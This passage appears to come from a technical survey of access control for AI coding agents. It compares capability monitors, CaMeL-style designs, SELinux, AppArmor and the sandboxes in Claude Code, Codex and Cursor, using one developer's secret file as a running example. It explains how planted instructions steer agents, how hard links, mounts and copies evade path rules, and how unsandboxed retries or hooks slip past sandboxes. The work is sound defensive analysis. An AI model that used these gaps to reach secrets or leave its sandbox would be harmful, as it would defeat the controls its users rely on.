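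This model was easy to steer, so a stronger one would probably show a smaller gap between the schemes, although the refusals don't depend on the model's judgment. The small size of the tasks is a more serious limitation. In a large project, it may be hard to tell from a request and a list of file names which files need changing, so the forecast could be wrong much more often than in two runs out of 75.

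### CapScope still checks names

In CapScope, the system presented in *Authority Is Not a String*, the model still requests files by writing strings. Bouras and colleagues classify the design as "a host-side reference monitor rather than an object-capability system", meaning that a component on the host checks every request against a policy. The monitor compares the canonical path with the agent's permissions, and then Pi's ordinary file tool opens the path with the user's full authority. Hard links and changes made between the check and the opening of the file therefore remain problems.

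The shell is a larger gap because CapScope's command check always admits common programs for reading and searching files, and these can read files outside the agent's read scope. The harness also lets every agent read the whole project by default, so in the tested setup Dana's `.env` would be readable even without the shell. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope doesn't provide confidentiality and that this needs a sandbox. Their results are evidence about how well it prevents unwanted writes and commands, not about whether it protects secrets.

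### Permissions that end with the subtask

CapScope fixes an agent's permissions for a whole session, so if the agent needs a file for only one step, a planted instruction it reads later can still exploit that permission. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that removes such leftover permissions. PORTICO works from a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a grant.

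In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout option to one source file and carry it through to a second file.

| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | makes the first file, its tests and the test command available |
| The agent tries to read some packaging notes | refuses, because the contract forbids them |
| The agent requests the second file | finds it in the contract and issues handles for the next step |
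| The agent reads and edits the second file | permits both through the handles |
| The tests pass | withdraws the handles |
| The agent tries an old handle | refuses |

A handle is a short reference such as `g0001:r1`, which means nothing outside PORTICO's own table. The table records which task, file and effect the handle covers and whether its grant is still open. If L(t) is the set of open grants at step t, the agent can use

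V(t) = initial permissions ∪ permissions from the grants in L(t),

minus anything the contract forbids everywhere. PORTICO removes closed grants from L before it considers the next request.

A grant can close only on an event that the monitor or the surrounding workflow observes, such as a passing result from tests that PORTICO launched itself. The model can't close a grant by writing that it has finished a subtask, or reopen one by explaining why it needs the file. Reopening a grant requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase.

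These handles resemble a numbered list of open files, but as Santos-Grueiro describes them, they stand for paths in the monitor's table, not files the monitor holds open. PORTICO canonicalizes paths before comparing them, which catches some aliases, but the monitor also depends on every file access going through it.

### What ending permissions costs

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of closure by comparing PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read a file again after its grant should have ended, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six scripted attempts to write through an expired handle, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version executed them all. Six cases with a live model, covering files, git and the network, had the same result.

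These results follow almost directly from the two designs, and Santos-Grueiro calls the scripted write test a check of the protocol. The results don't show how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in ordinary work.

On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents completed the task in 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed allow list and 180 under a coarse sandbox. Only 21% of runs succeeded with the initial permissions alone, so agents need to be able to request more. Every PORTICO run stayed within its contract, compared with just over 90% under the other two. But PORTICO enforced the same contracts that were used to score the runs, so a perfect score was likely. The completion results are therefore more informative than the compliance results.

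In a supplementary test on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model. A version that never withdrew permissions succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to grants that closed too early, contracts with no way to reopen them, and models that didn't request access again.

Somebody also has to write the contracts. Eight templates covered 70 test tasks, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write or review a contract.

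### CaMeL and its successors

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is an earlier design for agents that handle web and office tasks. In CaMeL, a capability is a tag on a piece of data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the design with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. One model sees only the request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.

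Willison had proposed this division in 2023, and DeepMind's researchers found a flaw in it. Text in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the tags against a policy. The policy can block the reminder if the address came from an untrusted email, or the system can ask the user first.

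CaMeL could stop an agent from posting customer details in reply to a bug report, even when every file permission is valid. But its planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. A coding agent usually has to read the code before it can decide what to change, so the design would need considerable adaptation.

The policies also prevent a lot of legitimate work. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026) ran CaMeL on 21 chat tasks from AgentDojo with four recent models. It completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and only 4 to 6 with them. Their own system, ELBA, completed 14 to 18 without policies and 8 to 10 with them. Both systems resisted all the benchmark's attacks even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues also tested ELBA with its sub-agents forced to obey the planted instructions. Up to 42% of the 735 attacks on each model then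 succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

Other researchers have extended CaMeL in several directions:

- Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before any tool runs. If a plan lacks a required approval, it fails immediately instead of at the last step, and the planning model can repair it.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models the design formally and proves that changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that the system treats as trusted.
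- Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but a misleading screen can still determine which of the planned branches the agent follows.

Google says CaMeL partly inspired a component of its Chrome browser that checks an agent's outputs. But that component is a language model, so it lacks the fixed rules that Willison valued in CaMeL.

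### Capabilities in the agent's own code

A model can use something closer to a true capability if it writes programs instead of making separate tool calls. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent writes code in the programming language Scala. That code can reach files only through an object that a trusted library passes to it for one block. The compiler rejects any program that tries to keep the object after the block ends, so the permission expires without anyone having to revoke it.

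TACIT can also let an agent work with a secret it can't see. It wraps the contents of files in designated folders. The agent's code may compute with the wrapped contents, but the compiler rejects code that would send them anywhere unprotected. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the text and the agent sees only asterisks. Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, including planted instructions and direct requests for secrets. No secret appeared in either agent's output when the wrapper was used, compared with leaks in 1.5% of trials with one model and 8.4% with the other when it wasn't.

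On 300 real programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. It solved about five fewer problems with TACIT, which is a small loss if the result holds for other models.

ELBA applies a similar idea in Haskell. Its file functions require a special Path value and won't accept text. A program starts with a Path for one folder and can derive narrower ones from it. ELBA follows symbolic links during this step and rejects any result outside the folder. The design removes the ambient authority of the agent's code, though hard links inside the folder are presumably still a gap. Zhou and colleagues measured ELBA on chat and bibliography tasks, not on coding.

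### How the designs differ

| | Who grants authority | What the agent's reference is | When authority ends | Inside a permitted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | a model's forecast, which code checks; the user can add to it | a path or command | with the session | no check |
| PORTICO | a written contract, with further grants on request | a handle for a path and an effect | at a trusted event, such as passing tests | no check once the command starts |
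| CaMeL | policies that people write | a tool name and tagged values | no set end; a policy decides at each call | no tracking inside the tool |
| TACIT | the person who sets up the library | an object in the agent's code | with the block of code | no check beyond a list of allowed commands |

CapScope requires the least work from Dana, because she only writes her request. PORTICO can follow the stages of a task more closely, but she would need a contract for each kind of task. A model could draft the contract from her request and the file tree, and she could correct it before work began. Neither Bouras and colleagues nor Santos-Grueiro tested this approach.

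Ending a permission early protects files from later changes better than it protects secrets. If PORTICO lets the agent read a password in `.env` for one step, the password remains in the model's context after the handle expires. TACIT's wrapper works better here because the password never enters the context. CaMeL also keeps the email's text away from the model that plans the work.

None of the four designs tracks what a permitted program does after it starts. Dana's test runner loads whatever code is in the project, including code the agent has just written. Letting one sub-agent edit and another run tests doesn't prevent this, because the tests run the edited code with Dana's authority. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's guarantee doesn't cover external commands, and recommend a short list of specific commands together with a sandbox. Bouras and colleagues also call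 for a sandbox, and Santos-Grueiro assumes that one is already in place.

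## Mandatory access control by label and by path

CapScope, PORTICO, CaMeL and TACIT can't track a program once it has started. The kernel can still check the program's file access, because every process must go through the kernel to open a file. The kernel's ordinary permission check gives Dana's agent the same access as Dana, but some systems add mandatory access control, a second set of rules that depend on which program makes the request. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) records that the workshop's participants agreed to call a policy mandatory if the system enforces it and users can't alter it.

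### Domains, types and a finite table

The same volume reprints the 1985 paper in which Boebert and Kain proposed type enforcement. They were designing a secure computer that had to print a document's classification at the top and bottom of every page. One program stamped the pages and another drove the printer. They had to prove both that the stamping program worked and that a hostile program couldn't bypass it or change the pages afterwards.

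Existing designs gave programs and files integrity levels and let information flow only from higher levels to lower ones. Boebert and Kain showed that this didn't work for the printer. If stamped and unstamped pages had the same level, the rules couldn't tell them apart, and a hostile program could alter the stamps. It could also alter them if stamped pages had a lower level. If stamped pages had a higher level, information had to flow upward, so every program in the chain needed an exemption.

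Type enforcement has no levels. Every running program belongs to a domain, every file has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. A second table lists which domains a program may enter by starting another program. For the printer, the two tables combine into this:

| Domain | Unstamped pages | Stamped pages | May start |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's programs | read, write | – | stamping program |
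| Stamping program | read | read, write | printer driver |
| Printer driver | – | read | – |

Anyone can check from the table that only the stamping program can write stamped pages and that the printer driver can read only those pages. The remaining work is to prove the stamping program correct and to inspect and test the driver.

Let T(d, t) be the table's entry for domain d and type t. A process in domain d may perform operation r on object o only if

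r is in T(d, type(o)).

The condition doesn't depend on the object's name, so an alias makes no difference. An omission is also safer than in a deny list, because the kernel refuses access when an entry is empty.

The table takes work to write and maintain. In *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX* (1995), Badger, Sterne and colleagues reported that type enforcement alone had "significant administrative costs" and that few people had adopted it. They proposed a simpler version.

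### How SELinux moves a program into its domain

SELinux, a security module that began at the US National Security Agency, brought type enforcement to Linux. Each file has a label that includes its type, and the file system stores the label with the inode. According to *Concepts* (2006), a chapter of the textbook *SELinux by Example*, SELinux allows no access by default, even to the administrator. Each allow rule names a domain, a type, a class of object (such as files) and the permitted operations. A request must also pass the ordinary Linux permission check.

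The chapter's main example is the program that lets users change their passwords. It has to write to the system's password file, which a user's shell must not touch. The program therefore needs its own domain, and three rules control how a process gets there from the shell:

- The shell's domain may execute the program's file.
- The program's file is a permitted entry point to the new domain.
- The shell's domain may change to the new domain.

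If the password program's file is the only entry point to its domain, the shell can't start any other program in that domain. Chromium's *SELinux in Chrome OS* explains that a separate rule can make the switch to that domain automatic when the program starts.

Without SELinux, the password program runs with the administrator's full authority, so a fault in it could expose any file on the machine. SELinux runs the program in a domain that limits it to the password files and the few other things it needs. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* adds that a process in an unauthorized domain can't write to the password file even with administrator privileges.

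### Dana's project as a table

Suppose Dana works on Linux and an administrator writes an SELinux policy for her shop. The policy gives `.env` the type "secret" and the other project files the type "source".

| Domain | Source | Secret | May start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's shell and editor | read, write | read, write | agent, test runner |
| Agent and its shell commands | read, write | – | test runner |
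| Test runner | read | read | – |

All of these processes run as Dana, but the kernel can now distinguish the agent from her. It denies the agent access to `.env`, whether by that name or through the symbolic link, the hard link `CHANGELOG.txt` or the mount at `/work`, because they all lead to the same inode and therefore the same label. Programs the agent starts stay in its domain unless a rule moves them to another one.

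The last row is the weak point, because the agent's own code runs in that domain and can print the password where the agent will see it. Boebert and Kain's tables rely on somebody having checked the program in each privileged domain. The entry-point rule determines which program starts in the domain, but not which project code it then loads. Dana would be safer if the test runner couldn't read `.env` either and the tests used a separate database whose password protects nothing important.

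### AppArmor and the dispute over paths

AppArmor is a Linux security module that uses paths in its rules. Each program it confines has a profile listing the paths the program may use, which can include wildcards, and the kernel denies access to the rest. When the program opens a file, the kernel finds the file, reconstructs the path that led to it and compares that path with the profile. Dana's administrator could give the agent access to everything under `src` with one line, without labeling any files.

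SELinux's developers strongly opposed adding a path-based module to the kernel. *Security Anti-Pattern*, a blog post from April 2006, presents the case against such modules at length. Its central objection is that one file can have several names with different permissions. In its example, a user can only read a system file under its usual name but can write to it through a hard link. If perm(n) is the set of operations a profile allows for the name n, a process can perform any operation in

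the union of perm(n) over all n with res(n) = o.

Administrators can't tell from the profile alone which programs can read the password file. The post concludes that they can't be sure the system enforces their policy as they intended.

One objection to path-based control is that renaming a file changes its protection, so a program allowed to rename files can in effect change permissions. Shared temporary folders are another problem. Programs often give their files random names there, so a rule has to match them by pattern, and a pattern that covers one user's files may cover everyone's.

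In a comment on *Kernel Summit 2006*, Crispin Cowan (2006) defended AppArmor on the grounds that it lists permitted files. A program could use an alias to get around a list of forbidden files, but a second name for a permitted file gives it no new access. Somebody could create an alias for the password file inside a permitted folder, but Cowan argued that this person must already have had the privileges to do so.

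He added that labels are ambiguous too, because many files can share one. To let a program reach only some of those files, an administrator needs new labels and has to change every policy that used the old one.

Cowan also wrote that a path always leads to exactly one file. A critic called Method replied that this was false because processes can have different root folders. AppArmor's profile for a name server permitted every path, on the assumption that the server would first confine itself to a small folder. If that step failed, the profile permitted access to the whole file system. Others answered that the profile should list the folder's real path and that AppArmor's developers were already changing how it handled such cases. The developers could repair this fault, but the problem with hard links comes from using paths at all.

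AppArmor's developers gave a fuller defense in the *AppArmor FAQ* (2007), which John Johansen posted to the Linux kernel mailing list. They accept that labels suit secrecy, because a label stays attached to the data. But they argue that paths suit integrity, because programs find files by name. For example, the login program needs a valid list of accounts at `/etc/passwd`, whichever inode is there. For the same reason, they aren't worried if somebody renames a file between the kernel's lookup and its check. The rule applies to the name the file has when the kernel checks it.

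A reply on the same list (*Re: AppArmor FAQ*, 2007) disputes the claim about integrity. AppArmor confines a program but doesn't mark the files it writes, so other programs may use malicious output without warning. This objection matters a lot for coding agents, because other programs run much of what the agents write.

The FAQ also argues that paths make AppArmor usable, because people normally refer to files by path and so can see what a policy grants. *Security Anti-Pattern* replies that "Being easy doesn't make it right" and describes a path-based system whose owners had to patch their applications to use predictable file names. But the limited adoption that Badger and colleagues reported supports AppArmor on this point, since a stricter system doesn't protect people who find it too much work to use.

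*TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security* (Corbet, 2008) reports that by April 2008 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had ruled that path-based modules were acceptable in the kernel. Some developers remained skeptical, but they could no longer block a module just because it used paths.

That June, another developer suggested converting AppArmor's paths to device and inode numbers when an administrator sets up a rule. Replying in the thread *security: pass path to inode_create*, Gruenbacher (2008) objected that the logs could then no longer show which alias a process had used. But he agreed that if a file's names have different permissions, only "the least restrictive of those paths" limits a process. Path-based systems must therefore control who may create aliases, and where.

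Cowan's defense depends on that control, which is hard to maintain in Dana's project. AppArmor can stop the agent from creating links or mounts, but Dana and her build tools also create them, and she already has a hard link to the password file. She also wants the agent to use everything in the shop except `.env`. A profile that permits the whole folder and excludes that one name relies on a deny list, which Cowan's argument doesn't cover.

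### How files lose their labels

A label belongs to an inode rather than a path, so when a program replaces a file with a new one, as programs often do, the new file may not have the old label. A reader of *Security Anti-Pattern* raised this objection. *Misunderstanding UNIX security*, a July 2007 post on the same blog, answers that programs that replace a file have always had to set the new file's permissions, and that SELinux can control which labels a program may assign. SELinux can therefore stop a program that handles secrets from leaking them into new files that other programs may read.

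This works when somebody has written a strict policy for the program, but Dana's editor has to save both secrets and source code. Each save replaces `.env` with a new file. Unless the editor copies the old label or a rule assigns one, the new file inherits the shop folder's label, "source". The agent can then read the password, although nobody has changed the policy. SELinux refuses access by default, but that doesn't help here because a rule permits the agent to read files labeled "source".

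Red Hat's *Maintaining SELinux Labels* shows what the standard tools do with labels unless a user chooses other options:

| Action | Label of the resulting file |
|---|---|
| Copy to a new file | usually the destination folder's |
| Copy over an existing file | the existing file's |
| Move | the original file's |
| Pack into a tar archive and unpack | a default label |

If Dana copies `.env` to `backup.txt` in the shop folder, the agent can read the copy. Moving a file can instead block access that should be allowed. If an administrator moves a page from a home folder to a web server's folder, the page keeps its old label, so the server can't read it.

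SELinux can also choose a new file's label based on its name, but Dana's editor creates the file under a temporary name, so a rule for `.env` wouldn't match. Keeping the settings file in its own folder, labeled with the type "secret", would be simpler because new files there would inherit that type. Dana would still have to watch for copies elsewhere, including any in git's history.

SELinux itself uses paths to repair some labels. A background program called restorecond watches for certain system files and corrects their labels when other programs create them with the wrong ones. The mailing-list reply calls this "somewhat inelegant" and points to RACF, IBM's access control system for mainframes, which keeps labels and canonical paths for all files in one database. Dana's administrator could also combine the two approaches on Linux by choosing labels by path and letting the kernel enforce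 them by object, as long as something kept the labels up to date.

An ordinary user can't load an SELinux policy, so a developer on a company laptop would need the administrator's help. Macs don't have SELinux. Makers of coding agents can't count on their users having SELinux or an administrator's help. An ordinary user's program can turn on Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on Macs, which is a reason to use them instead.

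### Identifying a program by its content

A third way to identify a file is by a digest of its content, as sudo can do for a permitted program. Linux has several components for this, including IMA and the newer fs-verity. IMA computes and records file digests, which administrators can use to show which software a machine has run. fs-verity protects a single file against changes and lets the kernel check its content against a digest.

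IPE, a newer security module, can use the result to decide whether a program may run. *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that IPE's rules use properties that nobody can change instead of labels or paths. For example, a rule may require a file to have a particular fs-verity digest or a valid signature. IPE's designers considered extending IMA instead, but the documentation says they feared breaking systems that already used it and preferred to keep recording files separate from blocking them.

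A program's digest stays the same if somebody renames or copies the file, but changes if even one byte changes. Digests therefore suit lists of permitted programs but work badly for lists of forbidden ones, because a slightly altered program no longer matches.

The documentation recommends IPE for machines with a fixed purpose, such as a firewall, and calls it "a long-way off" for general-purpose computing. Linux distributors usually sign whole software packages but not the files inside them. IPE can't verify code that a program generates in memory. It also can't verify a script unless the interpreter requests a kernel check first, because the kernel otherwise treats the script as an ordinary text file. Existing interpreters need changes to make that request.

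The tests in Dana's project are JavaScript, so IPE could verify the interpreter but not the code the agent has just written. Even if the interpreter requested a check, nobody could have approved that code's digest in advance. A digest of the password file would stop matching the next time the file's content changed. IPE is more useful for the harness and other programs that shouldn't change while the agent works, but its policies must have a trusted signature and be loaded by an administrator.

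### SEAgent, a mandatory policy for tool calls

Some researchers have applied mandatory access control to the agent's tool calls instead of its processes. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, present SEAgent, whose policy language borrows from SELinux. It labels tools, databases and agents, and the labels don't change while the system runs. A tool's label has five parts:

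- what it acts on: local data, something external, or a physical device
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- whether its output is general or personal

During each round of work, SEAgent builds a graph that records which tools, databases and agents have passed information to each other. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. The main rule against prompt injection blocks a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered external output came earlier in the chain. Other rules cover poisoned databases, untrusted agents, and personal data that an agent tries to email.

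Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions.

| Attack | Success without defense | Success with SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful tool use | 7–22% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in a database | 50–80% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39% | 0% |

These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. The rules also forbid the kinds of information flow that these attacks need, so the zeros mainly show that SEAgent enforces its rules reliably. For untrusted agents and confused deputies, the evaluation had no large benchmark and used a single case, in which a browser agent tries to make another agent unlock a door.

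SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was mixed. On API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use, it wrongly stopped only two tasks when the researchers combined each conversation into one request. Both involved a Wikipedia tool whose output they had labeled unfiltered. On the original conversations, with its memory component turned on, SEAgent averaged 68% correctness, compared with 73% for an unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, SEAgent averaged 50% and the unprotected agent 74%.

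Coding would probably produce many more false alarms. If Dana's agent fetches a bug report from a public website, the main rule would stop it from making a sensitive edit later in the same round, even the edit that fixes the bug. Dana could label the website as trusted, but the rule would no longer protect her from instructions planted there.

SEAgent also differs from SELinux by allowing a call when no rule matches, whereas SELinux refuses the access. Some SEAgent rules aren't fully mandatory by the workshop's definition, because they can prompt the user for a decision, and the user can then permit the same pattern permanently.

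The biggest difference for Dana's password is that SEAgent labels the tool that reads a file, not the file itself. The same tool reads `README.md` and `.env`, so both get the same label. SEAgent's rules can match text in a tool's arguments, but a rule for the path `.env` would miss its aliases. SEAgent also treats a shell command as one tool call and can't detect which files the resulting processes open. SELinux can deny each of those processes access to `.env`, but it doesn't track whether the agent read a stranger's bug report before starting them.

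## Operating system sandboxes in shipped agents

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor restrict shell commands with bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on Macs, none of which needs administrator rights. These tools identify files in different ways, so they don't all block the same aliases of Dana's password file.

### Bubblewrap builds a separate file tree

Bubblewrap gives a program its own file tree, which starts out empty. It then mounts the folders the program may use, each as read-only or writable. A file outside those folders has no path in the new tree, so the program cannot reach it through a different spelling of its path or a symbolic link.

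Leaving out a single file is harder. A tree that contains the shop folder also contains `.env`, the password file. The sandbox can mount an empty file over `.env`, and the symbolic link `config.txt` then leads to the empty file too. But `CHANGELOG.txt` is a separate directory entry for the same password file, so the mount does not cover it.

A mount also needs an existing file or folder to attach to. To block writes to a settings file that doesn't exist yet, Claude Code on Linux creates an empty, read-only placeholder while a command runs and removes it afterwards. Anthropic warns that if something kills the session first, the placeholder stays behind, and Claude Code can't save settings there until the user deletes it. Codex has a similar problem with rules that match files by pattern. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that on Linux, a rule denying every `.env` file at any depth may require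 a search for matches before the sandbox starts. That search would miss any matching file that a command creates later.

### Landlock attaches permissions to folders

Landlock is a Linux security module that a process can turn on for itself and its future children. For each rule, the process opens a folder and gives the kernel the folder's file descriptor and the actions to permit below it. In an example from Debian's copy of the documentation, a process opens `/usr` and permits only reading there. When the process later opens a file, the kernel looks for a rule on the folders above it. The process can add more sets of rules, but an action is permitted only if every set allows it, so added sets can only reduce access.

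Landlock ties permissions to inodes, not names, so the path a process takes to a folder makes no difference (Salaün, 2022, *Landlock LSM*). When Linux mounts an existing folder in a second place, both places share the same inodes (patch notes archived by Openwall, 2021). A rule for `/home/dana/shop/src` therefore still applies when that folder is also mounted at `/work/src`. Overlay mounts, which merge several folders into one, have their own inodes and need their own rules.

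The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* describes a file rule as a set of actions that a process may perform in a file hierarchy. Rules only grant access, so Dana can't permit the whole shop folder and then exclude `.env`. She would have to permit `src` and the other folders she needs one by one. As with other folder allow lists, the agent could still read the password file through a hard link in `src`. Landlock has a separate right for linking or moving files between folders, which can be used to stop the agent from creating such a link, but Dana's own programs could still create one.

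Landlock checks permissions when a process opens a file and attaches them to the descriptor. They stay attached even if the process passes the descriptor to a program outside the sandbox, which prevents a confused deputy attack. A descriptor that the harness opened before it turned on Landlock doesn't carry these restrictions, so the harness must not let the shell inherit one for `.env`.

### Seatbelt compares resolved paths

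Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, checks each access against a profile of rules. Anthropic notes that it compares the resolved path, so a rule that allows writing in `/tmp` must specify `/private/tmp`, the folder that `/tmp` links to. A rule against `.env` therefore also blocks access through `config.txt`, a symbolic link to `.env`. The rule presumably doesn't block access through `CHANGELOG.txt`, a hard link to the same file, because a hard link resolves to its own path.

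A sandbox that checks each access can protect files that don't exist yet. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a program that wraps a whole process in Seatbelt or bubblewrap, blocks writes to some git settings and other sensitive files. On a Mac, the block also applies in repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked files once, at launch, so the block doesn't cover a repository the agent clones later.

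In the next table, the bubblewrap tree contains the shop folder with `.env` covered, Landlock permits only `src` and the system folders, and Seatbelt permits everything except `.env`.

| Name | Bubblewrap | Landlock | Seatbelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | leads to an empty file | refused | refused |
| `config.txt`, a symbolic link | leads to an empty file | refused | refused |
| `CHANGELOG.txt`, a hard link | readable | refused | presumably readable |
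| `/work/.env`, through a mount | readable if the tree includes `/work` | refused | – |
| `backup.txt`, a copy | readable | refused | readable |
| a copy inside `src` | readable | readable | readable |

Landlock does best here because it has the shortest allow list. A bubblewrap tree with only `src` and the system folders would do just as well. Whether the rules allow a few folders or deny a few files matters more for protecting Dana's password than which tool enforces them.

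### What the three products ship

All three products limit where shell commands can write, but leave most of the machine readable by default.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | no | yes | yes, for commands that can run in it |
| Tool on Linux | bubblewrap | bubblewrap, with Landlock as a fallback | Landlock, with bubblewrap as a fallback |
| Reading | nearly the whole computer | open unless a profile restricts it | nearly the whole computer |
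| Writing | working folder, added folders, a temporary folder | workspace and temporary folders | workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | each new domain needs approval | off | a built-in list of developer sites |

All three use Seatbelt on Macs. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment, while Codex also has a native Windows sandbox.

The default read access includes secrets. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* says the folder with the user's login keys is always readable under the default setting. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the built-in network list includes GitHub. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can give commands a way to send data out. Cursor's defaults therefore let the same command read Dana's keys and contact GitHub. Codex also allows wide read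 access, but with the network off, a command cannot send the data anywhere directly.

Cursor added a stricter read mode on October 1, 2026. In this mode, the agent needs approval to read files outside the workspace, unless they're on an allow list. The list accepts patterns, but the sandbox can't match them. If Dana allows `~/notes/*.md`, the file tools can read only the matching notes, while a sandboxed command can read everything in `~/notes`.

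Some files stay read-only even inside a writable folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex protects the folders that hold git's records and Codex's own settings. Claude Code and Cursor protect their own settings, parts of git's configuration and the settings of some code editors. Without this protection, a sandboxed command could change what the harness or another program later runs with the user's full authority.

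### Who can switch the sandbox off

Each product lets users run without a sandbox unless an administrator prevents it. Codex has a full-access mode, and Cursor has a mode that runs every tool call automatically with no sandbox. A user's or project's sandbox settings file can also disable Cursor's sandbox, though team policies take priority over both. In Claude Code, a project's settings can't turn off file restrictions, so a stranger's repository can't disable them.

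Companies can require the sandbox through settings that employees can't change. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI does this for its own staff, with an administrator's file that permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes. Claude Code has similar controls, but a developer can usually still run a command outside the sandbox by typing it into the prompt. This is reasonable, since the developer could run the same command in any terminal.

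Products also differ in what happens when a sandbox can't start. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has turned on a setting that makes it exit. Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the selected policy. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents switch to unsandboxed execution inside containers without telling the user, so users should test the sandbox rather than rely on the setting.

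The model can also request to run a command outside the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, and Cursor's agent can do the same after a classifier reviews the request. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines who approves the retry, but a matching allow rule approves it without a prompt in any mode that permits such retries.

Dana has an allow rule for `npm test` and a deny rule, `Read(.env)`. After she turns on the sandbox, the deny rule also applies to her test runner, so the tests fail when they try to read the password in `.env`. Claude may then run them again outside the sandbox. If it does, her allow rule permits the retry, and the tests run with her full authority.

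Dana can turn off retries, or add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before each one. Her tests would then need another way to work. Most database drivers ignore the sandbox's network proxy, so they couldn't connect to her database even if they had the password. On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach a server it started, so the tests could start a temporary database.

She could instead list the test command as an exception that always runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code matches exceptions against the text of the whole line, and every command in the line has to match. Because this is an allow list, a missed match only leaves a command inside the sandbox. The greater danger is that a permitted command may run a script or test that the agent can edit, which would then also run outside the sandbox.

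### Tools that the sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's web tools, like its file tools, run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead. Hooks and local tool servers (separate programs that give the agent more tools) run with the user's full access. Claude Code applies its permission rules to tool server calls, but those rules can't limit what the server does during the call.

The two sets of file settings affect each other in only one direction:

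| Dana's setting | Read tool | Sandboxed shell command |
|---|---|---|
| `Read(.env)` in the permission rules | refused | refused |
| `.env` in the sandbox's list of denied reads | allowed | refused |

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code merges paths from the permission rules into the sandbox configuration but doesn't copy the sandbox's list back into those rules. A user who lists a secret file only in the sandbox configuration may test it with a shell command, get a refusal, and wrongly conclude that the agent can't read the file. Likewise, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the built-in tool that fetches web pages.

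Some settings close part of this gap. Claude Code's block on reads outside the working folders applies to both its file tools and sandboxed commands, as does Cursor's stricter read mode. Codex's permission profiles apply to local commands, but its tool servers and browser tools have separate controls. The code editor Zed sandboxes its terminal and web-fetching tools but not its other agent tools.

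Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code had run a project's code before the user agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a hook, and Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user agrees. A sandbox around shell commands would not have prevented this, because hooks run outside it.

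A user can put everything behind one boundary by running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Anthropic recommends this for unattended work. The boundary must let the harness write to the project and contact the model, so it has to permit more than a boundary around a single command.

### Anthropic's account of its own designs

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents. Anthropic still leaves the sandbox off by default. On most plans, the default is instead Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's documentation says this check is not an isolation boundary.

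In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a planted instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, originally avoided this problem by running entirely in a virtual machine, and no process outside the machine had the authority to grant exceptions.

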